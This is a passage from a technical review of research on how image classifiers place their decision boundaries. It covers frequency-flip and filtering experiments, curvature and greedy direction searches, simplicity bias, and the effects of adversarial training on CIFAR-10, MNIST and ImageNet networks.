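The new networks learned the flipped images almost as well as the originals on the two smaller datasets. LeNet reached 99.34% on flipped MNIST and 99.35% on ordinary MNIST, and DenseNet-121 reached 91.19% on flipped CIFAR-10 and 93.03% on ordinary CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.15% to 68.12% with flipped images, although Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues ended its training early to save computation. Networks trained on ordinary images performed poorly on flipped ones. For example, DenseNet-121 got 10.3% on flipped CIFAR-10, about the same as guessing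 among ten classes.

On MNIST and ImageNet, flipping the frequencies of the data also flipped the distances, so the boundary was now close at high frequencies and far away at low ones. CIFAR-10 provides no real test, because its distances are similar at every frequency and would look the same after a flip.

The flip helps distinguish between the two simplest explanations. If the network design alone determined where the boundary is far away, the profile would not change. If the data alone determined it, the new profile would be an exact mirror image of the old one, because the flip only turns the data around in the input space. The measured profiles reversed but were not exact mirror images, so the data had the larger influence in this experiment, but not the only one. For LeNet, the largest median distances fell from about 50 on ordinary MNIST to about 30 on flipped MNIST. Modas points out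 that distances at low frequencies never became extremely large, and that the work did not investigate the architecture's role.

### Removing high frequencies from the training images

A flip changes all frequencies at once. In a more selective test, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues kept only the 16 by 16 block of lowest frequencies in the CIFAR-10 images, a quarter of the total.

According to an early version of their paper, the hypothesis predicts that around each point of the boundary there is a smallest set of discriminative directions, made up of combinations of differences between training samples of the two classes. The boundary should be much closer along these directions than along others. Differences between low-pass images have no high-frequency part, so the boundary should be far away along high-frequency directions.

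This definition suits filtered images better than the artificial dataset, where every difference between two samples also contains noise. A set that captures the feature in that dataset has to include almost all noise directions.

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained a DenseNet-121 on the low-pass images and measured its distances to the boundary from ordinary test images. As predicted, the median distance at high frequencies was very large. It also became very large when they took a network already trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 and trained it further on low-pass images for a few epochs (passes through the training set). But the invariance did not extend to every image. In the highest-frequency block, Modas reports a 5th percentile of 5.05 for the distance, so for about one image in twenty the boundary was still roughly as close as it typically is in a network with ordinary training.

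The networks' accuracy on low-pass images gives a check that doesn't depend on DeepFool. Low-pass filtering moves an image only along high-frequency directions, so a network that is invariant to those directions should give the same answer for the filtered image as for the original.

| Network | Trained and tested on ordinary images | Trained on low-pass, tested on ordinary images | Trained on ordinary, tested on low-pass images |
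|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 89.39% | 85.16% | 61.4% |
| ResNet-18 | 90.05% | 85.47% | 46.99% |
| DenseNet-121 | 93.03% | 89.67% | 27.45% |

The three networks trained on low-pass images also performed well on ordinary images, which include high frequencies. All three were slightly more accurate on ordinary images than on low-pass ones, where DenseNet-121 reached 88.51%. Networks trained on ordinary images performed poorly when the high frequencies were removed, as one would expect if their decision boundaries are close in those directions.

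The size of the loss differed greatly between networks with similar accuracy on ordinary images. Distance explains only part of this. In the plots of Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues, median distances on test images reached about 15 for VGG-19 and about 5 for the other two networks, which fits the smaller loss of VGG-19. But ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 had similar distances, and their losses still differed by almost 20 percentage points. The distance is the length of the shortest path to the boundary within a block, whereas filtering moves an image in a direction determined by the data, and the boundary may be much farther away in that direction.

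Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues also conclude that CIFAR-10 has discriminative features at high frequencies. Low-pass training alone does not prove this. It shows that the boundary is close in high-frequency directions only when the training images vary in them, but that variation might have little to do with the classes. Their next experiment provides better evidence.

### Forgetting and relearning high frequencies

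Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues made two filtered copies of CIFAR-10. The low-pass copy was the same as before, and the high-pass copy contained only the 16 by 16 block of finest patterns. They trained a DenseNet-121 on both copies together, then for 30 epochs on the low-pass copy alone, and finally for another 30 epochs on both.

| Stage of training | Accuracy on low-pass images | Accuracy on high-pass images |
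|---|---|---|
| Both copies | 86.59% | 57.29% |
| Low-pass copy only | 87.81% | 10.01% |
| Both copies again | 86.1% | 59.11% |

An accuracy of 57.29% with ten classes is far above chance, so the finest patterns of CIFAR-10 carry information about the class. After the second stage, the network could no longer use any of this information. This is an example of what researchers call catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned from old data as it continues training on new data.

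The distances changed in the same pattern. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues measured them at each stage for 1,000 low-pass test images. After the first stage, the boundary was close at all frequencies. It moved very far away at high frequencies in the second stage and moved back in the third. They suggest that the nearby high-frequency boundaries had separated low-pass from high-pass images.

The boundary's retreat in the second stage is informative because the low-pass images didn't require it. Those images have no high-frequency content, and the network had classified them almost as well before that stage. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues conclude that a boundary lasts only as long as the training data contain the features that hold it in place. But their experiment doesn't show what removes the boundary once those features are gone. One possible cause is weight decay, which they used for all their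 CIFAR-10 networks. It steadily shrinks weights during training and could erase the network's dependence on features that the data no longer contain.

### Usable information that a network ignores

On MNIST, the boundary can be distant even where information is present, unlike in the experiments described so far, where a distant boundary went together with missing information. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues removed the 14 by 14 block of coarsest patterns from the images and trained a ResNet-18 on the result. It classified 98.71% of the filtered test images correctly, compared with 99.53% for the same design on ordinary MNIST. The remaining patterns therefore contain nearly everything a network needs to recognise the digits.

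Networks trained on ordinary MNIST make little use of high-frequency detail. Their boundary is far away at high frequencies, and the ordinary ResNet-18 classified only 15.73% of the high-pass images correctly. That accuracy is weaker evidence than the distances, because removing all coarse patterns would also lower the accuracy of a network that relied on both coarse and fine ones. After high-pass training, the median distances were below about 10 across the whole range of frequencies, so the network's design doesn't prevent a nearby boundary at high frequencies. As predicted, the high-pass network's boundary also moved farther away at low frequencies.

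MNIST thus contains the same information more than once. Modas reports that training on low-pass MNIST does not reduce accuracy on ordinary images, so either group of patterns is nearly sufficient by itself. When both are available, the networks rely on the coarse one. This resembles the preference for colour over shape that Hermann and Lampinen found when both predicted the label perfectly.

The contrast is slightly weaker than the word "high-pass" suggests, because removing one corner block leaves three quarters of the table, including patterns that are coarse in one direction and fine in the other. The edge of a vertical stroke, for instance, varies quickly from left to right but slowly from top to bottom. Much of the 98.71% may come from such patterns rather than from those that are fine in both directions, which the diagonal blocks at the high-frequency end measure.

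In either case, a distant boundary shows at most that this network doesn't use a direction's information about the class around these samples. The direction may still carry that information. The experiments test the opposite inference, from a nearby boundary to a discriminative feature, more directly. Although one reviewer had been much less sure, the committee's summary of the NeurIPS paper by Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues states as fact that an image is nearest to the boundary in the directions of the discriminative features.

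### Do the features cause the distances?

The reviewer of Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues' paper who had asked about DeepFool was more concerned about causation, and called the link between discriminative features and short distances "only tenuously substantiated". The reviewer thought the artificial dataset was too simple to rule out some other, unknown cause for the pattern in real images, and asked for more convincing evidence of causation on a real problem.

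Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues replied that the features of real datasets are unknown, so the only way to study their effect is to manipulate the data. They named two other possible causes of the pattern, the network design and the training algorithm. The flip changes only the data, yet the distances also flip. After low-pass training, the network also becomes invariant to directions that no longer carry information. Modas repeats this argument and its conclusion that the information in the data "necessarily" causes the distances.

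The reply eased the reviewer's main concern reasonably well, but the reviewer advised the authors to distinguish cause, effect and correlation more clearly. Another reviewer raised the paper's score on the condition that the final version address all possible confounding factors.

The experiments show that the training data affect the distances, because the distances changed greatly when only the data changed. The forgetting experiment is especially convincing because it produces the effect, reverses it and produces it again in a single network. Together, these results rule out the architecture alone as the source of the profiles.

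But the amount of variation in the data could also explain these results. In natural images, coarse patterns vary much more from picture to picture than fine ones do, so the flip changes both where the class information is and where the data vary most. Low-pass training likewise removes all class information and all variation from the high frequencies. A network that placed its boundary close to the data in the directions where the data vary most would also pass the flip test on MNIST and ImageNet.

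The experiment on the artificial dataset does not clearly separate the two explanations. The dataset could do so, because its noise directions vary without carrying information, but the feature has a standard deviation of 2.5 or 5 and each noise direction a standard deviation of 1, so the discriminative direction is also the one that varies most. The linear theory separates them better. With N = 10,000 and a feature half as large as the noise (ε = σ/2), it predicts that the boundary is about 50 times as far away along a typical single noise direction as along the feature. This shows that information can matter more than variation, though the result covers only a linear classifier after one step.

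A different intervention could settle the question for real images. Randomly swapping the high-frequency parts of the training images would leave each image with a realistic amount of fine detail, but that detail would no longer be related to the image's class. The boundary should then move away at high frequencies if its distance depends on information about the class, and stay close if variation alone is enough. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues report no such experiment.

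## How many directions lead to a nearby boundary

A short distance to the boundary along one direction suggests that the network uses the corresponding feature, but only if the boundary is much farther away in most other directions. If the boundary were equally close in hundreds of unrelated directions, a short distance along any one of them would be weak evidence. However, the number of near directions depends on how one counts them.

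### What a count of directions measures

Even a flat boundary can be near in many directions. A lemma in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) implies that k directions at right angles to one another can all reach a flat boundary at √k times the margin, which is the distance to the boundary's nearest point. A linear classifier with a single feature therefore has 25 such directions in which the boundary is only five times the margin away.

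Tramèr and colleagues used this construction to count directions in networks trained on MNIST, allowing perturbations of length 5. For a fully connected network, they found an average of 44 directions per image, 25 of which also fooled a second network. For a convolutional network, they found 15, of which 2 fooled a second one. A single flat boundary at a distance of 0.75 would also give 44 directions, because 0.75 × √44 is about 5. The count depends on how large the permitted length is compared with the margin, so it isn't a count of features. Paiton and colleagues also found that the method rotates the directions when it clips pixel values to the permitted range. In their check of 100 MNIST images, no two directions were still exactly at right angles.

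A greedy search is more informative. It finds the direction in which the boundary is nearest, then repeatedly finds the nearest direction at right angles to all the earlier ones. With a two-class linear classifier, an exact greedy search ends after one step, because movement at right angles to the weights never reaches the boundary. With L classes, it ends after at most L − 1 steps. *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017) notes that the perpendiculars to a linear classifier's boundaries span only L − 1 dimensions, or nine for CIFAR-10, whereas those of deep networks typically span more dimensions than there are classes.

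Even the greedy count does not measure how many features a network uses. Suppose a two-class linear classifier gives equal weight to 50 features. The nearest direction is a mixture of all 50, and the boundary is about seven times as far away along any single feature. The search would find only the mixture. If it finds other nearby directions in a deep network, either another class is close or the boundary is curved.

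### Curvature and shared directions

The curvature of the boundary at a point, in a given direction, is one divided by the radius of the circle that best fits the boundary in that direction. A flat boundary has zero curvature. The principal directions are the mutually perpendicular directions along the boundary in which the curvature takes its extreme values, called the principal curvatures. A cylinder, for example, has one principal direction around it, where it curves, and one along its length, where it is flat. Curvature here is positive if the boundary bends around the sample and negative if it bends away.

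When the boundary has positive curvature, meaning that it bends around the sample, a step at right angles to the shortest path can also reach it. For example, if the margin is 1 and the radius of curvature is 10, such a step reaches the boundary at a distance of √19, or about 4.4. It would never reach a flat boundary.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks*, measured the curvature near 1,000 CIFAR-10 images in two small convolutional networks. The boundary was almost flat in most directions and clearly curved in a few, more often negatively than positively. (A table in the 2017 preprint, *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, has the signs the other way round from its text.)

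The decision boundary curved along the same directions near many images. Fawzi and colleagues collected the directions in which it curved most near 100 training images and extracted the 200 directions that best summarised them. The boundary also curved strongly along the leading directions in this set near images that had not been used to find them. Noise within these 200 directions changed the predicted class more often than equally strong noise outside them.

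The next table shows how much of the length of various changes lies within the 200 directions.

| Change to the image | LeNet | Network-in-Network |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial perturbation | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Random noise | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Difference between two random images | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The 200 directions account for about 41% of the squared length of an adversarial perturbation in LeNet, compared with 6% for random noise. Squared lengths add up across directions at right angles, so the other 59% lies outside the 200, and Fawzi and colleagues go too far when they call the network invariant to all other directions.

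In the last row, differences between images have only about 1% of their squared length in the shared directions, much less than random noise has. The boundary in these two networks is therefore near in directions where images differ unusually little. This counts against the explanation that networks simply place their boundary close to the data in the directions where the data vary most.

### Class scores along the shared directions

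Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, asked whether networks also use such directions to classify ordinary images. They looked for shared directions separately for each class:

1. Use DeepFool to move every image that the network assigns to another class to the boundary with the chosen class.
2. At each point reached, compute the second derivatives of the difference between the two scores, which describe how this difference curves.
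3. Average the results over all images and extract the directions with the most positive and most negative curvature.

ReLU networks are piecewise linear, so their curvature is zero wherever it is defined. Jetley and colleagues therefore approximate curvature from how the gradient changes over short steps.

They then moved images along these directions and recorded the class scores. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, one direction for the class "frog" looks like a faint pattern of diamond stripes. Adding it to a picture of a deer made the network classify the deer as a frog, and it had a similar effect on most other images. Another direction made the network assign pictures of frogs to other classes. Moving images along flat directions had almost no effect on the scores, even over long distances.

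The curves of score against distance had nearly the same shape for different images, mainly shifted up or down, so each direction contributes to the score almost independently of the rest of the image. Subtracting a pattern usually had about the same effect as adding it. Jetley and colleagues suggest that this is because contrast often reverses in natural images. A bird against the sky, for example, can be black or white.

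Removing everything else from the images tests how much the networks rely on these directions. In many cases, the networks classified the images about as well as before with only a fairly small number of the most curved directions, but much less accurately with the same number of flat directions. Accuracy was nearly the same on training and test images, so the class information in the curved directions also applies to new images. Directions extracted from a large set of DeepFool perturbations, without measuring curvature, gave the same pattern.

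Jetley and colleagues also confined DeepFool to subspaces of different sizes and found that it needed smaller perturbations in subspaces that contained more of the images' content. This relationship is partly automatic, because adding directions to a subspace cannot lengthen the distance to the boundary or reduce the share of the image that the subspace contains.

### Removing directions from the images

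If networks classify images by the same directions that make them vulnerable, removing those directions should reduce both accuracy and vulnerability. Jetley and colleagues tested this on 2,000 ImageNet pictures with AlexNet, an early deep network. They removed fine detail from each picture by shrinking it from 227 pixels per side and enlarging it again. They generated the perturbations by attacking the original network with DeepFool.

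| Pixels per side after shrinking | Accuracy | Classes changed by the perturbation | Classes changed by a perturbation ten times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 227 (no change) | 57.75% | 100% | 100% |
| 200 | 55.80% | 32.75% | 97.65% |
| 150 | 53.50% | 35.55% | 95.65% |
| 100 | 48.10% | 41.65% | 88.30% |

Accuracy fell by almost ten percentage points at the smallest size, as expected. The perturbations, however, lost most of their effect at 200 pixels, where accuracy had dropped by only two points, and regained some of it at smaller sizes.

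Shrinking the images to 200 pixels probably undoes most DeepFool perturbations because DeepFool stops just beyond the boundary. The shrinking removed about a sixth of the perturbations' length, which was enough to return most images to their original class. When the perturbations were doubled, 77.25% of images changed class, up from 32.75%. The apparent gain in robustness therefore comes mostly from using perturbations that barely crossed the boundary. When Jetley and colleagues attacked the network and the shrinking step together, the attack was as effective as before.

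At 100 pixels, tripling the length of the perturbations changed the class of about 60% of the images. Even perturbations ten times as long are only about 1.5% as long as the images. By the rule for random subspaces, a perturbation along a single random direction among the 30,000 that remain would have to be about 170 times as long as the margin to reach the boundary. What was left of the perturbations therefore still pointed towards the boundary much more closely than a random direction would.

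The experiment only indirectly supports the claim that useful and vulnerable directions overlap, because shrinking removes fine detail whether or not it belongs to the directions that Jetley and colleagues identified.

### Fifty directions around each image

Shared directions describe a network's average behaviour across many images. Paiton and colleagues instead searched around individual images, using 100 correctly classified CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class. They studied ResNet-50 and the larger WideResNet-70-16, each with ordinary and with adversarial training.

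The search is greedy. At each step, it looks for the shortest perturbation that changes the class, keeps all pixel values within the permitted range and is at right angles to all earlier perturbations. The distances it finds are upper bounds, as with other attacks. The search was limited to 50 directions, and it reached that limit for every image.

The table shows how many of the 100 images have a ResNet-50 decision boundary within a given distance along the first, fifth and tenth directions. The counts come from the accuracies that Paiton and colleagues published.

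| Distance | Ordinary training: 1st / 5th / 10th direction | Adversarial training: 1st / 5th / 10th direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 / 17 / 12 | 5 / 0 / 0 |
| 0.25 | 98 / 92 / 89 | 12 / 0 / 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 28 / 4 / 4 |
| 1 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 60 / 28 / 19 |
| 2 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 97 / 85 / 81 |

A change of length 0.25, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, alters each value by less than half a percent of its range. After ordinary training, 89 of the 100 images have at least ten directions, all at right angles to one another, in which a change this small reaches the decision boundary. People start to notice the changes needed to reach the boundary only beyond the 50th direction after ordinary training, and at about the 20th after adversarial training.

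A single flat boundary can't explain these distances. For at least 43 images, all ten are between 0.1 and 0.25, whereas a flat boundary more than 0.1 away allows at most six such directions within 0.25. Nine flat boundaries, one for each other class, might account for the first ten directions, but an exact greedy search would then have ended after nine, and this one continued to 50. Some later directions could result from search errors, but a boundary that bends is the more natural explanation.

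The boundary might still be far away between these directions, so Paiton and colleagues drew 100 random directions within each subspace and searched for the boundary along each. As they added dimensions, the average distance to the boundary grew smoothly and more slowly than the number of dimensions. In a few cases, the boundary was much farther away between two of the directions found than along either of them.

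Slow growth is weaker evidence than it may seem, because even with one flat boundary, the typical distance in a random direction would grow more slowly than the number of dimensions, in proportion to its square root. Paiton and colleagues also left out boundary points outside the permitted pixel range. This excluded up to 60% of the sampled directions in the network with ordinary training, probably including many with the longest distances.

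On MNIST, the distances grew faster. In the network with ordinary training, the boundary was within 2 along the first direction for about 98% of the images, but beyond 2 along the tenth for about 95%. For most images, the search found fewer than 30 directions. This fits the earlier finding that MNIST networks respond mainly to coarse patterns. But MNIST pixels are mostly fully black or white, so the limits on pixel values rule out many movements, which may account for part of the difference.

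### Curvature after ordinary and adversarial training

Paiton and colleagues measured curvature at the boundary points nearest to 50 of the images, in versions of ResNet-50 with smooth units in place of ReLU. At every point, the boundary curved positively in some directions and negatively in others. After ordinary training, the average curvature was usually negative, which agrees with what Fawzi and colleagues found.

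The boundary curved more within the subspaces found by the greedy search than within random ones, as one would expect if curvature brings it near in so many directions. Adversarial training flattened the boundary most near the images and within the greedy subspaces, and much less within random ones. Results for WideResNet-70-16 were similar, but covered only ten images. Distance and curvature depended much more on the kind of training than on which of these two closely related designs was used.

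Adversarial training also changed which classes lie nearby. In ResNet-50, the near directions led to a more even mix of other classes for eight of the ten original classes. In WideResNet-70-16, this was true for six. For cat images, the mix became more even in one network and less even in the other. With ten images per class, such differences may be due to chance.

Paiton and colleagues argue that earlier studies calculated curvature incorrectly. They tested two earlier formulas on spheres, whose curvature is known, and both gave errors. One of them, which Fawzi and colleagues also print, is correct only if the gradient has length one. The other rescales the gradient to length one. Its reported errors are exactly those caused by including an extra zero for the direction perpendicular to the boundary, so its values along the boundary are correct. The earlier findings are probably sound if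 their calculations used a rescaled gradient.

### Many weak features or none

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues concede in a footnote that adversarial examples cast doubt on their claim that networks build boundaries only along discriminative features. Every image has fifty directions that lead to a nearby boundary, which might seem to refute the claim.

Fifty directions with a nearby boundary are less than 2% of the 3,072 input dimensions. Along a single random direction, the boundary should be about 55 times as far away as at its nearest point, so a short distance still distinguishes a direction from most others. CIFAR-10 networks should also have many such directions, because they seem to use features at all frequencies.

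In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) report another seemingly contradictory result. They estimated how many dimensions are filled by the inputs that a network assigns to one class with more than 90% confidence. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the number was about 3,060 of 3,072, compared with 10 to 20 for real images of one class. Even for the most robust of 18 networks, it was about 250. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that nearly any image must lie close to every class.

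But invariance would also produce a region with so many dimensions. A linear classifier that uses only one feature assigns half of the space to each class, and each half has the full number of dimensions. The method may also inflate the figure. Salvatore and colleagues start from random noise, which varies in all 3,072 dimensions, and change it until the network is confident. If small changes are enough, the results will also vary in nearly all dimensions. Their finding is therefore compatible with a network that depends on few directions.

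It is harder to decide whether the near directions are weak but genuine features. The experiments of Ilyas and colleagues, in which networks learned real classes from adversarial perturbations alone, suggest that many are. However, *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) points out that when the data have far fewer dimensions than the input space, the boundary can be near in many directions that lead away from the data, and these directions need not carry any information.

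*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) and *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) offer a further explanation based on superposition, in which a network represents more features than a layer has dimensions. The features' directions therefore overlap, and activating one feature slightly activates others. Few features are active at once in ordinary images, so the overlap does little harm, but an attacker can activate many together. If 100 features each have an activation of 0.1 and an overlap of 0.1 with a target feature, they raise the target's activation by 1. Each of these features may be useful on its own, although the combination never occurs in a real image. A short distance to the boundary along the combined direction would then show that the network uses the component features, but the combined direction would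 not itself be a discriminative feature.

The best evidence that networks use such directions as features comes from Jetley and colleagues, who found that networks could still recognise images projected onto the shared directions. This evidence doesn't necessarily apply to the 50 directions around a single image. Paiton and colleagues chose those directions only because the boundary was near, and did not test whether the directions carry information about the class.

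## How small shifts of the training samples move the boundary

In the experiments described so far, researchers moved the boundary by removing or rearranging whole groups of features, but much smaller changes can have a similar effect. When Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues shifted the samples of an artificial dataset by a small fraction of the noise in the data, the network switched from one feature to another. They argue that adversarial training exploits the same sensitivity.

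### Two features of different sizes

The dataset has 10,000 samples in 100 dimensions and two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. A random rotation again spreads the features over all input values. Before the rotation, each sample has three parts:

- The coordinate along the first direction, u1, is εy. A single flat boundary at zero separates the classes.
- The coordinate along the second direction, u2, is 20k for one class and 20k + 10 for the other, where k is a random whole number from −3 to 2. The classes alternate in steps of 10 from −60 to 50, so a classifier that uses only u2 needs 11 boundaries.
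- The other 98 coordinates are noise with a standard deviation of 1.

Each feature alone is enough to classify the data perfectly, as long as ε is above zero. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained the same ten-layer network as before on versions of the dataset with different values of ε, and measured the median distance to the boundary along u1 and u2. Test accuracy was 100% for every version. When ε was below 0.2, the network was almost invariant to u1 and separated the classes by the alternating pattern along u2. When ε was above 0.5, it used only u1.

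Raising ε from 0 to 0.5 moves each sample by 0.5, about a twentieth of the typical length of its noise (√98, or about 9.9). The old boundary would still be correct, because the pattern along u2 classifies the samples perfectly for any ε, but training no longer finds that boundary.

The switch also brings the boundary much closer to the samples. Neighbouring groups of opposite classes are 10 apart along u2, so a boundary halfway between them has a margin of 5. Along u1, the classes are 1 apart at ε = 0.5, which leaves a margin of 0.5, or 0.25 if ε is the gap between the classes in this experiment, as it probably is in the first artificial dataset. A training algorithm that maximised distance in input space would therefore not make this switch.

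Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues hypothesise that training tends to place all samples of a class in the same connected region, joined by straight paths if possible. When ε is small, a straight path between two samples of one class runs almost parallel to u2 and passes very close to the position of the other class, so a boundary that avoids crossing such paths is hard to find. When ε reaches about 0.5, such a boundary becomes much easier to find, and the network switches to it.

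The result did not depend on the random seed. A small amount of weight decay did not help the network find the linear solution at lower values of ε, and kept it from learning the training data at all. But these checks don't test the hypothesis about straight paths, and Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues leave open whether other biases could cause the same switch.

Sampling noise may be part of the reason. In the earlier calculation of a linear classifier after one training step, if we leave out u2, the linear feature adds Nε² to a new sample's score for the correct class, where N is the number of training samples. The 98 noise coordinates add a random amount with a standard deviation of √(98N), or about 990. At ε = 0.2 the feature adds 400, and the classifier would be right about 66% of the time. At ε = 0.5 it adds 2,500, and the classifier would be right about 99% of the time. The linear feature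 begins to stand out from the noise in roughly the range where the network adopts it. If this is the cause, the switch should come at a smaller ε with more training samples, but Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues used 10,000 samples every time.

### Simplicity bias

Simplicity bias is the tendency of training to find simple solutions. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, studied it with similar data at about the same time. They measured the simplicity of a feature by the smallest number of linear pieces a boundary needs to classify as accurately as possible with that feature alone. By this measure, u1 needs one piece and u2 needs 11.

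One of Shah and colleagues' datasets has one linear coordinate and 49 coordinates in which the classes alternate over five regions. Any one of the 50 coordinates is enough to identify the class. They tested which ones a network uses by replacing the values of some coordinates with values from other, randomly chosen samples. Performance fell to chance when they replaced the linear coordinate, but replacing the other 49 all at once changed neither performance nor the distribution of the network's scores. Yet the same networks reached 100% accuracy with the alternating coordinates when the linear one was missing.

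The preference was equally strong in images. Shah and colleagues stacked a handwritten digit on top of a CIFAR-10 photograph. One class paired the digit 0 with cars, and the other paired the digit 1 with trucks. Four standard image networks classified these pictures perfectly using only the digit, although one of them, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone. This agrees with the MNIST experiment described earlier, in which networks ignored usable high-frequency information.

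A network may use the simpler feature even when it is less reliable. In another dataset, the linear coordinate could predict the class with at most 95% accuracy, while each of the other coordinates, along which the classes alternate over seven regions, could predict it perfectly. The networks still used only the linear coordinate and reached about 95% accuracy on new samples.

Shah and colleagues also proved a version of this result for networks with one hidden layer. Their data have one linear coordinate, one coordinate with three alternating values, and noise. After a few steps of gradient descent, the weights on the linear coordinate are roughly √d times as large as those on the alternating coordinate, where d is the number of dimensions. The weights on the alternating coordinate have hardly changed from their random starting values. Shah and colleagues state that this holds even if the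 gap between the classes is much smaller in the linear coordinate.

As in the experiment of Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues, the networks have a smaller margin than the data allow. The margin of a classifier that averaged all d features would grow in proportion to √d, whereas the margin of a network that uses only one feature stays the same as d increases. Shah and colleagues also looked for a single perturbation that changes the class of many samples. For a network trained on the 50-coordinate data, 99.6% of this perturbation fell on the linear coordinate, and for a network trained on the stacked images, 99.3% fell on the digit. In these cases, the directions in which the boundary is close correspond to the feature the network uses, as the hypothesis about distance and features predicts.

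The dataset of Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues suggests a limit to simplicity bias. For ε between 0 and 0.2, the simplest feature separates the classes perfectly, but the network uses the one that needs 11 boundaries. Simplicity therefore can't be all that determines which feature the network uses, and the size of a feature must matter too.

The training algorithm also affects the boundary. In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared gradient descent with Adam, a widely used alternative that rescales each weight's update by the recent size of its gradient. In their two-dimensional data, one class forms a single cluster on the left and the other forms two clusters on the right, one above the other. The best boundary bends around the single cluster. Gradient descent produced a straight boundary that used only the horizontal coordinate, while Adam produced a bent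 boundary that used both coordinates and was closer to the best one.

Vasudeva and colleagues proved this difference for a simplified Adam that uses only the sign of each gradient. Because all its steps are the same size, it learns a feature with a weak gradient as fast as one with a strong gradient. Adam also gave larger margins overall on digits with a coloured patch that predicted the class too. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues used gradient descent for all their artificial data, so a network trained with Adam might switch features at a different ε, or keep using both. But Shah and colleagues found a strong preference for the simplest feature with several optimisers, so changing the optimiser may weaken that preference without removing it.

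### Adversarial training and high frequencies

Adversarial training also shifts the samples only slightly. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues used PGD with shifts of Euclidean length up to 2 on MNIST and 1 on CIFAR-10. For ImageNet, they used an existing network trained with shifts of up to 3. They then measured the distance to the boundary in the same DCT blocks as before.

The boundary was farther away than after ordinary training, as expected, but the increase was largest at high frequencies in all three datasets. On ImageNet, the boundary after ordinary training was already much farther away at high frequencies than the training shifts could reach. On CIFAR-10, where ordinary training gives a nearby boundary at all frequencies, the boundary moved far away at high frequencies.

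Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues decomposed the perturbations of 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images by frequency and found nearly all of their energy (squared length) at low frequencies in every epoch. The samples therefore moved mostly in low-frequency directions, while the boundary moved most in other directions.

They compare this to the two-feature dataset, in which a small shift along u1 makes the network invariant to u2. They think adversarial training exploits this sensitivity to hide some discriminative features from the network. On CIFAR-10, these would be the high-frequency features.

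The comparison shows that such an effect is possible, but it doesn't explain why the network stops using the high-frequency features in particular. In the artificial dataset, the shift makes the feature along u1 larger, and the network stops using the other one. Adversarial shifts push samples towards other classes, which should make the low-frequency features less reliable, yet the network keeps using them.

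A simpler explanation is that the shifts can cancel small features. Suppose a feature has the value 0.3 for one class and −0.3 for the other. A shift of 0.5 along it can turn 0.3 into −0.2, so a network that relied on this feature would misclassify the shifted sample. The same shift would not change the sign of a feature with values of 3 and −3. If the high-frequency features of CIFAR-10 are small, adversarial training would penalize the network for relying on them. Once the network no longer used them, shifting samples along them would not raise the loss, and the perturbations would contain little high-frequency energy. The spectrum of the perturbations may therefore be partly a result of the invariance rather than its cause.

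Adversarial training also provides the flip test that CIFAR-10 lacked, because the distances now differ between frequencies. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues repeated adversarial training on images with low and high frequencies exchanged, and adapted the attack so that it could change the underlying picture in exactly the same ways as before the exchange. The energy of the perturbations moved to the high frequencies, and the profile of distances also flipped.

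Flipping the images reduced robustness more than ordinary accuracy. With ordinary training, DenseNet-121 lost less than two percentage points of accuracy on flipped CIFAR-10. With adversarial training, its accuracy under attack fell from 54.9% on the original images to 42.3% on the flipped ones. The network's design therefore seems to matter more when the network has to be robust.

### Shifting one hundred samples

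Adversarial training shifts every sample. To test the effect of shifting only a few, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues took a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and randomly picked 100 of the 50,000 training images. They replaced each one with a version that DeepFool had moved just across the boundary, kept its original label, and continued training. Test accuracy remained at 90%.

The boundary moved much farther away from the 100 shifted images in the direction of the original perturbation, but it moved far less around 1,000 unchanged training images.

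The boundary had to move somewhat, because the shifted images lay just beyond it and the network could fit their labels only by moving it past them. The size of the change and the fact that it stayed local are more informative. In the two-feature dataset, a small shift of all samples made the network drop a feature everywhere. Here the network became less sensitive to certain directions around a few images and hardly changed elsewhere. A large distance to the boundary along a direction around one image is therefore weak evidence about other images, even when the network has just learned to ignore that direction around the first image.

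Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues compare these images to the support vectors of a support vector machine, a classifier that maximises the margin. Its support vectors are the samples closest to its boundary, and the boundary would stay the same if all the others were removed. The researchers note that a deep network, by contrast, does not necessarily maximise the margin, and that the samples that determine its boundary need not be the nearest ones, which makes them much harder to identify. The experiment shows that a few samples can move the boundary, but not that the boundary would stay the same without most of the others, so it supports only part of the comparison.

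### Injected features and catastrophic overfitting

Adversarial training with PGD is slow because it computes several gradients for every shift. Fast adversarial training uses a single step instead, usually the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes every pixel value by the same amount r in whichever direction raises the loss. This often works at first, but the network may then undergo catastrophic overfitting, losing all its robustness to stronger attacks within a few training iterations while still resisting FGSM.

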